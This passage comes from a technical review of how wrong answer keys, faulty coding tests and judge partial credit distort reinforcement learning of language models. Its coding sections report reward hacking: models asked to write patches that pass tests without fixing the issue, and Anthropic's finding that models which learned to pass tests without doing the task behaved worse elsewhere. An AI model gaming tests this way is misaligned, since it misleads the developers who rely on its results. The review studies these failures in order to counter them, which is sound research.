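Human mistakes did similar damage in a test on database queries. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into the query language SQL, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The corrected set had fewer wrong rewards but also 372 more usable problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from learning wrong queries.

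### How much do the studies disagree?

Rahman and colleagues describe Qwen as robust in mathematics when up to 70% of the answer keys are wrong. Zhu and Kang find no safe proportion of wrong keys for a Qwen model in the same subject, but the two groups' experiments differed in several ways.

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2,048 | 12,769 |
| Wrong reference | Model's most frequent rejected answer | Model's own rejected answer, rechecked |
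| Training steps | 496 | About 600 |
| Passes through the data | About 15 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| KL penalty weight | 0.001 | 0 |
| Accuracy measured on | 16 random samples per problem | The most likely output |

The papers disagree partly because they compare different things. Rahman and colleagues claim that the Qwen models still gained from training at 70% noise, whereas Zhu and Kang measure how much worse models do than if they had trained on correct keys. Both can be true. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained almost 30 points on MATH-500 from eight problems with correct keys, so it could lose several points to wrong keys and still improve a great deal. At low noise levels the results hardly conflict, since a loss of 1.5 points would be hard to see in Rahman and colleagues' curves.

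The way Rahman and colleagues made the wrong keys may also matter. Some of a model's most frequent rejected answers are likely to be correct answers that the verifier failed to recognise, and they don't describe checking for these as Zhu and Kang did. If 16.4% of their supposedly wrong keys were also correct, the share of wrong keys would be 59% instead of 70%. That modest change would matter much more for *Spurious Rewards*, where the keys were supposed to be 100% wrong. Qwen can learn a lot from eight problems, and Zhu and Kang removed about 2,500 that had correct keys.

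The length and strength of training probably explain some of the rest. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model trained entirely on wrong keys peaked at around step 200 and then declined, so stopping there would have made the keys look less harmful. Rahman and colleagues trained for nearly as many steps, but with a learning rate one fifth as high and a KL penalty, both of which keep the policy closer to its starting point. But their models were trained on each wrong key about five times as often. No one has varied these settings one at a time.

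Prior training explains why Llama does worse than Qwen, but not this disagreement, because both studies used Qwen models with extra mathematical training. Clipping can't explain it either. Both studies made one update per batch, so each update started from the policy that had generated the answers, and clipping had almost no effect.

The 10-point loss Zhu and Kang found on AIME is less reliable than their 9-point loss on MATH-500. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 10 points over two years is only six problems, while 9 points on MATH-500 is 45. The evidence suggests that a model with strong prior training can still improve when many answer keys are wrong, but that it would do better with correct ones.

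### Online label refinement

Since models often find the correct answer to a problem despite its wrong key, Yang and colleagues use the model's own answers to repair the keys during training. Their method, online label refinement, works as follows:

1. For the first five passes through the data, the model trains on the original keys. In each pass, the system records the most common of the eight answers to every problem, called the majority answer, and the share of answers that agree with it.
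2. From then on, it fits a straight line to each problem's record of shares and checks whether the slope is above 0.05 per pass.
3. It also checks whether the current majority answer is the one that has been in the majority most often.
4. If both conditions hold, the majority answer replaces the key for that pass. Otherwise the original key applies.
5. GRPO computes the rewards from the resulting keys.

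For example, suppose the majority answer to the earlier problem is 12 in each of six passes, with 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 of the eight answers agreeing. The slope is about 0.08, so 12 replaces the wrong key of 15. If six answers had agreed in every pass, the slope would be zero and the wrong key would stay. The method can therefore miss wrong keys on problems that the model solved reliably from the start. The share of answers that agree can't rise above 1, so the slope eventually falls below the threshold and the original key returns.

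The next table gives the results for the same model and problems as before, with the gain over plain GRPO in points.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive labels, refined | Gain | Active labels, refined | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.9% | +0.4 | 44.0% | +5.8 |
| 30% | 44.4% | +5.7 | 38.7% | +1.7 |
| 50% | 44.9% | +8.8 | 41.9% | +6.4 |
| 70% | 38.9% | +2.1 | 37.2% | +2.2 |
| 90% | 37.4% | +1.2 | 25.1% | +3.4 |

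With 50% active labels, more than 90% of the replacement keys were correct, and the method replaced or confirmed the keys of over 40% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.0% without the slope condition and to 37.2% without the consistency condition. The method added negligible computing time.

Keeping the original keys as a fallback also seems to help. Training on majority answers alone, with no keys, reached 36.9%, slightly better than plain GRPO with half the keys wrong but well below refinement. Keeping only the examples with the smallest training loss, a common technique for noisy data in supervised learning, left the model at 18.1%, below its starting point. Under GRPO the loss is smallest when all eight answers get the same reward, so this technique selects problems from which the model learns nothing.

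The gains from refinement are less certain than they appear in the table. With 50% active labels, the chosen slope threshold of 0.05 gave 41.9%, but 0.025 gave 35.4% and 0.075 gave 36.8%, close to the 35.5% without refinement. Such a narrow peak could be partly luck. Two other models with 8 billion parameters gained only 0.3 to 1.2 points in mathematics, again with half the keys wrong, although the original model gained 3.6 to 5.6 points with a larger set of 4,000 problems.

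An answer can also become more common for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model only for agreeing with its own majority answer on science problems, it ended up answering 0 to unrelated questions, even when its written reasoning had reached the correct result. An answer of 0 that spreads this way has a rising share and a consistent history, so it could meet both of Yang and colleagues' conditions.

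## Coding tasks graded by faulty tests

Many different programs can do the same job, so a coding task can't have a simple answer key. The verifier runs the program and tests what it does. A faulty test, like a wrong answer key, makes the same mistake every time. But it may reject only some correct programs, so the policy can still earn rewards on the task, partly for features unrelated to correctness.

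### How a test suite becomes a reward

In the simplest case, a test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should return. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard reward:

reward = 1 if the program returns the expected output for every input, and 0 otherwise

When a program must pass every test to earn the reward, adding tests reduces false positives by catching more wrong programs, but it can create false negatives because one faulty test is enough to reject a correct program. If each test had an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct program, a suite of 10 tests would reject it about 10% of the time and a suite of 100 about 63% of the time.

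Larger tasks come from public software projects. Each starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, and uses the tests that programmers added when they fixed it. A coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands, gets the issue and the code but not the tests. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch earns a reward of 1 if the changed code passes the tests that the old code failed and still passes the ones that the old code passed.

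Before adding a coding task to a collection, builders usually check only that the old code fails the tests and the programmers' own fix passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this check shows the reward is attainable. It doesn't show that every correct patch earns the reward, or that only correct patches do.

### Tests that reject correct programs

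SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks, which OpenAI selected in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February 2026. It covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

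- 35.5% had narrow tests, which require details that the issue doesn't mention. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.
- 18.8% had wide tests, which check for extra functionality. In one task, the original fix dealt with three issues and the tests cover all three, but the agent gets the description of only one.
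- 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the benchmark's other 362 tasks in this way.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were also broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The estimate includes tasks whose tests are too lenient as well as too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

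These audits suggest what a narrow test would reward if someone trained on it, though they aren't direct evidence about training because both benchmarks measure finished models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Rewarding the model for passing such a test would reinforce remembering the original fix.

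### Tests that accept wrong programs

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for tests that are too lenient by asking language models to write patches that pass the tests without resolving the issue. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the original fix and compared their behaviour. The same comparison can be made with patches from training data, and Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with patches from an untrained 9-billion-parameter model.

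| Patches | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written to fool the tests, 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of tasks accepted one that behaved differently from the fix |
| Written to fool the tests, same tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% of tasks accepted one |
| 873 accepted patches in SWE-smith training data | Coding agents | 6.9% wrong |
| 485 accepted patches in R2E-Gym training data | Coding agents | 5.4% wrong |
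| 1,854 accepted patches on SWE-Gym tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.1% wrong |

The upper two rows show how many tasks have a gap that a determined attacker can find, a number that rises with the attacker's skill. The lower three rows show how many accepted patches were wrong when the model was trying to solve the task. None of these figures is a false positive rate.

The 26.1% is higher than Rajan's figures partly because Zhang and colleagues counted any patch that broke existing behaviour, whereas Rajan looked for errors in cases that the issue describes. One wrong patch in Rajan's sample, for example, loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. Language models made the final judgements in both studies. When two researchers from Zhang's team checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were. The true share could therefore be lower than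 26.1%, but it could also be higher, because another 37.3% of the accepted patches remained undecided.

### Random test errors

Two kinds of experiment measure how such errors affect training. The simpler kind adds random errors to good tests. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. Each time a problem came up, the researchers made a new random draw and, with probability p, inverted every test result for the whole group of answers.

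Inverting all the results in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, each advantage is on average (1 − 2p) times its correct value, which leaves 40% of the learning signal at p = 0.3. The trained model scored within 1 point of the error-free result at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. At 40%, the best score in each run was on average 8 points lower.

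The same error rate did more harm when errors affected individual answers or tests rather than whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the final score was 88% with whole groups inverted, 86% with whole answers inverted and 85% with single test results inverted. Most of these settings had only two runs, but a difference is plausible because independent errors also change which answers rank highest within a group.

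Plesner and colleagues also varied the false positive and false negative rates separately, but their design can't show which error is worse. When only one type of error affected a group, every answer in it got the same score, so the policy could not learn from that group which answers were correct. Swapping the two rates therefore left the learning signal unchanged. The researchers note that none of their controlled experiments models a test that consistently misses the same kind of error, which is the usual fault in real test suites.

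### Training without the flawed tasks

Zhang and colleagues studied lasting errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. Two language models judged every check in the tests and flagged those that might reject a correct patch. The models then wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed in the flagged detail. The researchers counted a check as faulty only if it rejected such a fix when their system ran it.

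Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had a faulty check. Faulty checks were most common among tasks that the untrained model never solved. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had an unrepaired faulty check, compared with 20% of those that the model solved in some of eight attempts. Two researchers who didn't know the verdicts reviewed some of the flagged checks. They found all 8 from never-solved tasks faulty, but only 25 of the 37 from other tasks, so the real difference between the two groups may be larger.

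The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs each:

- The original set was a sample of SWE-Gym tasks with their original descriptions and tests. The researchers had already screened out unusable, duplicate and clearly underspecified tasks, and they limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the set.
- The filtered set replaced the 77 never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks that the model sometimes solved.
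- The audited set contained only tasks that had passed the audit, and matched the original set in difficulty.
- The hardened set was the audited set with extra tests to catch wrong patches.

The model trained on the audited set outscored the one trained on the original set by 2.4 points on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Training on the filtered set gave no improvement on average across the two benchmarks.

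Dropping tasks that the model never solves doesn't help, because flawed tasks of this kind are nearly harmless. When all eight patches get a reward of 0, they waste computing time but don't change the policy. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves do more harm. Suppose six of eight patches are correct, but the tests require a function name that only two of those six use. The update then favours those two over the other four correct patches, so the policy learns to guess the name. Such tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups that changed the policy, and the filter for never-solved tasks kept them.

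Auditing only the never-solved tasks would therefore miss the errors that most distort what the policy learns. It could still recover useful training tasks, since never-solved tasks made up 54% of the pool from which the researchers drew the original set, and some became solvable once their descriptions were complete.

### Training with more tests

The hardened set added 493 tests to 143 tasks, and the new tests caught about a quarter of the known false positives. On the hardened tasks, the average training reward was 13 points lower than with the audited set. But when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the model trained without them, its reward fell by about as much. The tests had changed the grades without noticeably changing the policy, and there was no detectable difference between the two models' scores on either benchmark.

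In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) found a similar result on simpler problems. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests or about 105 generated tests per problem, with five runs of 400 steps for each. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new problems graded with generated tests, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Zhang had decided before the experiment that a loss under 1.5 points would be acceptable.

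A simple check before training identified the problems likely to produce false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. On problems where the check found such programs, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

Egashira and colleagues' models had collapsed under systematic false positives, but here the share of false positives stayed flat. It didn't grow in two other models over 800 steps either. Several findings help to explain this:

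- The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and the programs showed no common trick. On the problem that produced the most wrong code, all 55 wrong programs were different. The policy had no single phrase or shortcut to repeat.
- When a group contained both correct programs and false positives, both got the same advantage, so training didn't favour the wrong ones.
- Only about 48% of the 2,821 false positives were really wrong. The others had failed the generated tests for different reasons, for example because a test rejected correct code or used an invalid input.

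The reward sometimes favoured wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive. This might matter more with larger models, longer programs or more training. Zhang limits the conclusion to the conditions tested.

Neither result shows that false positives are harmless, or that false negatives are worse. Zhang and colleagues removed every task with a known false negative that they couldn't repair, but their new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives. SWE-bench Verified also accepts some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write such patches could still score well. Arctic-SWE, another project that Zhang and colleagues mention, reports gains from stronger tests, although from single training runs.

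### Effects outside coding

Scores on coding problems also would not show whether a model's behaviour had changed elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned in production training to pass tests without doing the task also behaved worse in other situations. Chuyifei Zhang argues that this effect depends on whether the model's behaviour reads as cheating, and the wrong MBPP programs read as honest attempts. On that view, two policies could receive the same number of false rewards and generalize very differently, but the MBPP experiment did not test this.

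### Adding tests without rejecting good programs

Generated tests also misgrade some solutions. The suites in *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) accepted 91.4% of correct solutions and rejected 87.8% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.79. For one problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), new tests cut the false positive rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of supposedly correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 80.52%. As a result, measured J fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. This may understate the quality of the new tests, because some of the newly rejected solutions may have been wrong. The paper's manual inspection suggests that the original tests had missed many subtleties of the problem.

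An easy safeguard is to run each new test on a solution known to be correct. Rajan found that 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model failed on the original fix, so they would have rejected a correct patch. Using this check and a second one, that the new test fails on the wrong patch, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. But the first check can't show that a new test accepts other correct solutions, since a test that works only with the original fix's function names would still pass.

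*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) allows for faulty generated tests by rewarding programs according to the share of tests they pass. A correct program that fails one faulty test out of 40 loses little reward, but a wrong program that passes 39 of the 40 also gets nearly full reward.

People can repair faulty tasks by hand, but careful repair is slow. According to Rajan, engineers spent 404 hours on a second version of SWE-bench Pro, about 33 minutes per task, and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks sampled from the new version and still found a gap in 23 of them.

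### A second judge

A language model could also check the tests' results or replace the tests. Instead of running the tests, Plesner and colleagues used a model as a judge to predict whether each program would pass each one. The policy's best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90% when the tests were run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70%, and the true score later declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. They did only one run with each judge.

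Judges are better at spotting weaker models' mistakes. In a side experiment, Chuyifei Zhang asked two strong models to tell the small model's false positives from its correct programs without running them. They reached AUROCs of about 0.89 and 0.79, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on their own false positives. Their scores on each other's false positives were about as low, but the comparison was too imprecise to show whether a model is worse at detecting its own mistakes. A judge that works early in training might therefore become less useful as the policy improves.

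A judge's approval of a repair is also unreliable. Rajan had a model judge whether new tests would block a wrong patch, then ran the tests. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked this way, 30 were wrong. Zhang and colleagues used their judges mainly to flag possible errors, and confirmed an error only after a program had reproduced it. Even then, a model had to judge whether the alternative fix was reasonable. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the two models' verdicts differed or were uncertain, each model reviewed the other's example and they debated the result. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

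### Completing the task description

When a test requires something that the issue doesn't mention, the simplest repair may be to add it to the description. Zhang and colleagues added a list of missing requirements and usually left the tests unchanged. A test that had rejected correct patches for using the wrong function name became fair once the agent knew which name to use. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the untrained model's successes from none to seven out of eight. Successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight across the repaired tasks, but did not increase on unchanged tasks when the researchers measured them again.

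This method works only if the requirement can be stated without giving away the solution. Two language models checked for such leaks, and each repaired task had to pass the audit again. Only 184 of 588 repair attempts met both conditions, and the researchers removed the tasks they couldn't repair. The audited training set included 42 repaired tasks, so its advantage of 2.4 to 2.7 points comes mainly from replacing flawed tasks. The researchers didn't measure how much the new descriptions contributed.

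## Partial credit from language-model judges

Many tasks have neither an answer key nor tests, so a second language model often grades the answers. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), for example, the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria for the task. The reward is the share of criteria met, so an answer that meets six of ten earns 0.6.

A score of 0.6 can be accurate for a failed answer and still train the policy to produce more answers like it. GRPO uses only how each score compares with the others in its group, so the effect of partial credit depends on the policy's other answers to the same prompt.

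### A failure that beats the average

*The Peril of Preference* (Garg and Venkatesh, 2025) points out that GRPO gives a failed answer a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's mean. This happens often on hard problems, because most of the group fails and the mean is itself a failing score.

Suppose that scores below zero are failures, and that four answers score −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3. Subtracting the mean, −0.75, leaves +0.45 for the last answer and −0.15 for each of the others. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.26, gives +1.73 and −0.58. Under right-or-wrong rewards, a lone correct answer among four would also get +1.73, but these four failures would all have scored the same and left the policy unchanged.

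Random variation in the scores makes this worse. *ODRPO* (2026) reports that judges' scores on scales such as 1 to 10 vary with the prompt's wording and by chance. If four equally poor answers score 2, 2, 2 and 3, the last again gets an advantage of +1.73. A mistake on one answer can also change the sign of another answer's advantage because, as *SetGRPO* (2026) notes, each advantage depends on the whole group's scores. If the judge mistakenly gave one of the −0.9 answers a 1, the mean would be −0.275, and the −0.3 answer would have a slightly negative advantage.

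### A minimum for the baseline

Garg and Venkatesh propose correctness relative policy optimization (CoRPO), which changes only the baseline:

baseline = the larger of the group's mean and the lowest score that counts as correct

With a threshold of 0, the four failures have advantages of −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3, all negative. Once the group's mean rises above the threshold, CoRPO uses the mean as the baseline, as GRPO does. Four acceptable answers that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a baseline of 0.5, which pushes the policy away from the two weaker ones. A simpler version always uses the threshold as the baseline, so all four acceptable answers have positive advantages and there is less pressure to prefer the best.

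Garg and Venkatesh trained Qwen3-8B as a verifier. The model rated two programs for the same problem, and its reward depended on how well the difference between its ratings matched the true labels. In a batch of 512 attempts from early GRPO training, 18% were failures with a positive advantage.

The table gives the share of pairs for which at least one of 16 attempts was right. The training data came from coding problems, and most pairs had one correct and one incorrect program.

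| Pairs | GRPO | Fixed threshold | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first correct | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| Code, second correct | 86.3% | 89.5% | 86.3% |
| Code, both incorrect | 50.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Code, both correct | 89.6% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Mathematics, first correct | 79.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mathematics, second correct | 81.4% | 87.1% | 81.4% |

CoRPO was no better than GRPO on the kind of pair it had trained on, but it did better on three of the four unfamiliar kinds. The differences are small. The percentages for pairs of two incorrect or two correct programs are consistent with totals of 50 and 48 pairs, so CoRPO led by three pairs in each row. The fixed threshold did better than GRPO on all four unfamiliar kinds and better than CoRPO on two of them.

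The measure is also easy to do well on, because when one program is correct and the other isn't, a model that ranked them at random would almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts. A higher figure could therefore mean that the model's verdicts vary more, without being more accurate on average. In another experiment with CoRPO, replacing the 0-to-10 ratings with a four-point scale raised the average accuracy of single attempts on familiar pairs from 37% to 56%, while the share of pairs with at least one right attempt fell from 85% to 83%.

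A negative score also doesn't always make a failed answer less likely. Suppose a policy gives only two kinds of answer, one scoring −0.9 with a probability of 75% and the other scoring −0.3 with a probability of 25%. Making one kind less likely makes the other more likely, and three strong pushes away from the worse kind outweigh one weak push away from the better kind. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each kind, the group of four above leads to exactly the same update under CoRPO as under GRPO without scaling, and the better failure becomes more likely under both.

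Like Cai and colleagues' forward correction, a fixed baseline changes individual updates but not their average direction. CoRPO moves probability from the group's failed answers toward answers the policy didn't try. Garg and Venkatesh suggest that this extra exploration explains the gains on unfamiliar pairs.

CoRPO's guarantee also depends on the scores being right. If a judge scores a failure above the threshold, the failure can still have a positive advantage. The experiment did not test this, because its rewards came from true labels.

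### What partial credit is for

Someone who uses graded scores might reply that the scores are meant to reinforce the better failures. If a policy can't yet solve a problem, the answer that scores −0.3 may be the best available step toward a solution. *Learning from Failures* (2026) objects to right-or-wrong rewards because, when a group contains a success, they give every failure the same negative advantage, however close it came.

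Some practical experience supports the reply. Lee and colleagues' simulated robots learned better from predicted progress than from predicted success. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a search agent only on whether its final answer was correct. The agent stopped improving after about 2,000 steps, when it was still worse than a smaller published agent, although this doesn't show that partial credit would have fixed the problem. *GOPO* (2026) goes further than GRPO in rewarding relative quality. It keeps only the order of the scores and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2, so the best answer in a group gets +2 even if every answer fails. It is intended for tasks with no checkable answer, where CoRPO may have no clear threshold to use.

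*Physics-R1* (2026), by contrast, recommends right-or-wrong rewards for physics problems. Partial credit increases the spread of scores within a group but hardly changes the average distance between correct and wrong answers, so dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal for correctness. Partial credit also ranks wrong answers against each other, which the policy can exploit. Combined scores can also penalize correct answers. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer can have a negative advantage if it does badly on the other parts of the score. *CriPO* (2026) warns that adding up criteria can penalize useful behaviour. The only answer to meet a difficult criterion may still score below the average because it misses two easy ones.

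Partial credit may need adjusting. *Beyond Binary* (2026) rewards programs for passing some of their tests, but weights the tests differently because they vary in difficulty and rewarding the plain pass rate misdirects training.

A better failed attempt deserves reinforcement only if it makes later success more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses this condition for a simplified policy.

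### Which answers gain probability

In its simplest model, the policy stores one number for each possible answer, and a higher number means a higher probability. Training changes the number for answer y at the rate

probability of y × (reward of y − average reward)

The second factor is the advantage. The first makes the policy's most common answers change fastest, so a common answer with a small advantage can outgrow a rare one with a large advantage. In the drawer task, by contrast, outcomes with equal rewards grow by the same factor however common they are.

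The next table shows the first update for three answers with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. In the first case, the judge scores all three correctly, and the average reward is 0. In the second, it wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 instead of 0.8, and the average reward is −0.9.

| Answer | Probability | Change with correct scores | Change with mediocre scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.05 × 1 = +0.05 | 0.05 × 1.9 = +0.095 |
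| Mediocre | 50% | 0.50 × 0.8 = +0.40 | 0.50 × (−0.1) = −0.05 |
| Bad | 45% | 0.45 × (−1) = −0.45 | 0.45 × (−0.1) = −0.045 |

With correct scores, the mediocre answer's number grows eight times as fast as the best answer's. After 1,000 such updates at a learning rate of 0.01, the mediocre answer's probability is about 94%, and the best answer's has fallen from 5% to about 2%. Progress then nearly stops, because the average reward is close to 0.8 and the policy rarely gives the best answer. The best answer needs more than 20,000 updates to reach 50%, compared with about 830 with the wrong score.

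### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The paper uses this analysis to sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises.

An error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average score at the start of training. The average only rises in this model, so the wrongly scored answer stays below it and doesn't gain probability. The exception is an error on the best answer, which the policy needs to find. Errors on answers that the policy hardly ever gives are also benign.

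An error can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy produces more often than the best one, as in the example.

Scoring errors can harm training in two ways. If a bad answer scores higher than the best one, training can lead to reward hacking. If it scores above the average but below the best answer, and the policy gives it more often than the best answer, training can stall on it. Partial credit for a common failure can cause this stalling, so the paper addresses the same problem as Garg and Venkatesh, but its remedy is to change the scores. Changing the baseline would make no difference in the three-answer model, because the average update would stay the same.

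The model treats the answers as unrelated, so learning one doesn't directly help with another. Without this assumption, the conclusion can reverse. If the mediocre and best answers have enough in common, reinforcing the first also makes the second more likely. If they are very similar, giving the mediocre answer a low score can prevent the policy from ever learning the best one. The defense of partial credit holds in this situation. If reinforcing the mediocre answer instead makes the best one less likely, the stall lasts longer and can be permanent.

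### Judging a reward model by the harm it does

Developers usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy. Each test example has a preferred answer and one or more worse ones, and the reward model is right if it gives the preferred answer the highest score. The paper's harm-aware version also accepts a wrong ranking if every worse answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers. For example, if that average is 0.5, a reward model that gives the preferred answer 0.3 and a worse one 0.4 has ranked them wrongly, but training is unlikely to make either answer more probable.

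To compare the two measures, the researchers trained each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models, repeating each run three times. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. They checked how well each measure, computed before training, predicted the ranking of the 13 reward models by how much they improved the policy.

The harm-aware measure usually predicted the improvement better than ranking accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the best harm-aware score usually gave a better trained policy. But its rank correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to differ clearly from zero, so the evidence comes from the pattern across several models and datasets. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently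 help. All the measures were much less predictive when the test examples came from a standard benchmark instead of the training prompts.

### When to give partial credit

The paper tested partial credit directly for rewards that a program can check. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions in every answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the answer followed both.

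When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. But with some pairs that started out unequal, the model learned both instructions quickly from partial credit and failed to learn them from the all-or-nothing reward.

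The paper therefore advises against a general rule for choosing between partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards. Its results favour all-or-nothing rewards when partly correct answers are much more common than fully correct ones and the policy already gives some fully correct answers. For policies that give almost none, the paper cites earlier work that began training with partial credit and later switched to all-or-nothing rewards.

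### The starting policy

CoRPO differs from GRPO only when the group's mean reward is below the threshold, so it matters most for a policy that mostly fails. But the policy must still be able to produce a correct answer, because in a group of failures CoRPO makes the attempted answers less likely without identifying a better one.

The theorem about stalling assumes a much more extreme starting point than the example above. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad answers must have a total probability of 4% to 8% and the best answer less than about one in a million, which leaves more than 90% for the mediocre answer. The example and some of the paper's simulations start far outside these limits, and the policy still stalls. The theorem also assumes exact average updates, in which even an answer with a probability of one in a million has some influence. In a real run with eight answers per prompt,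 the policy would almost never sample that answer, and scoring the mediocre one lower would not help to find it.
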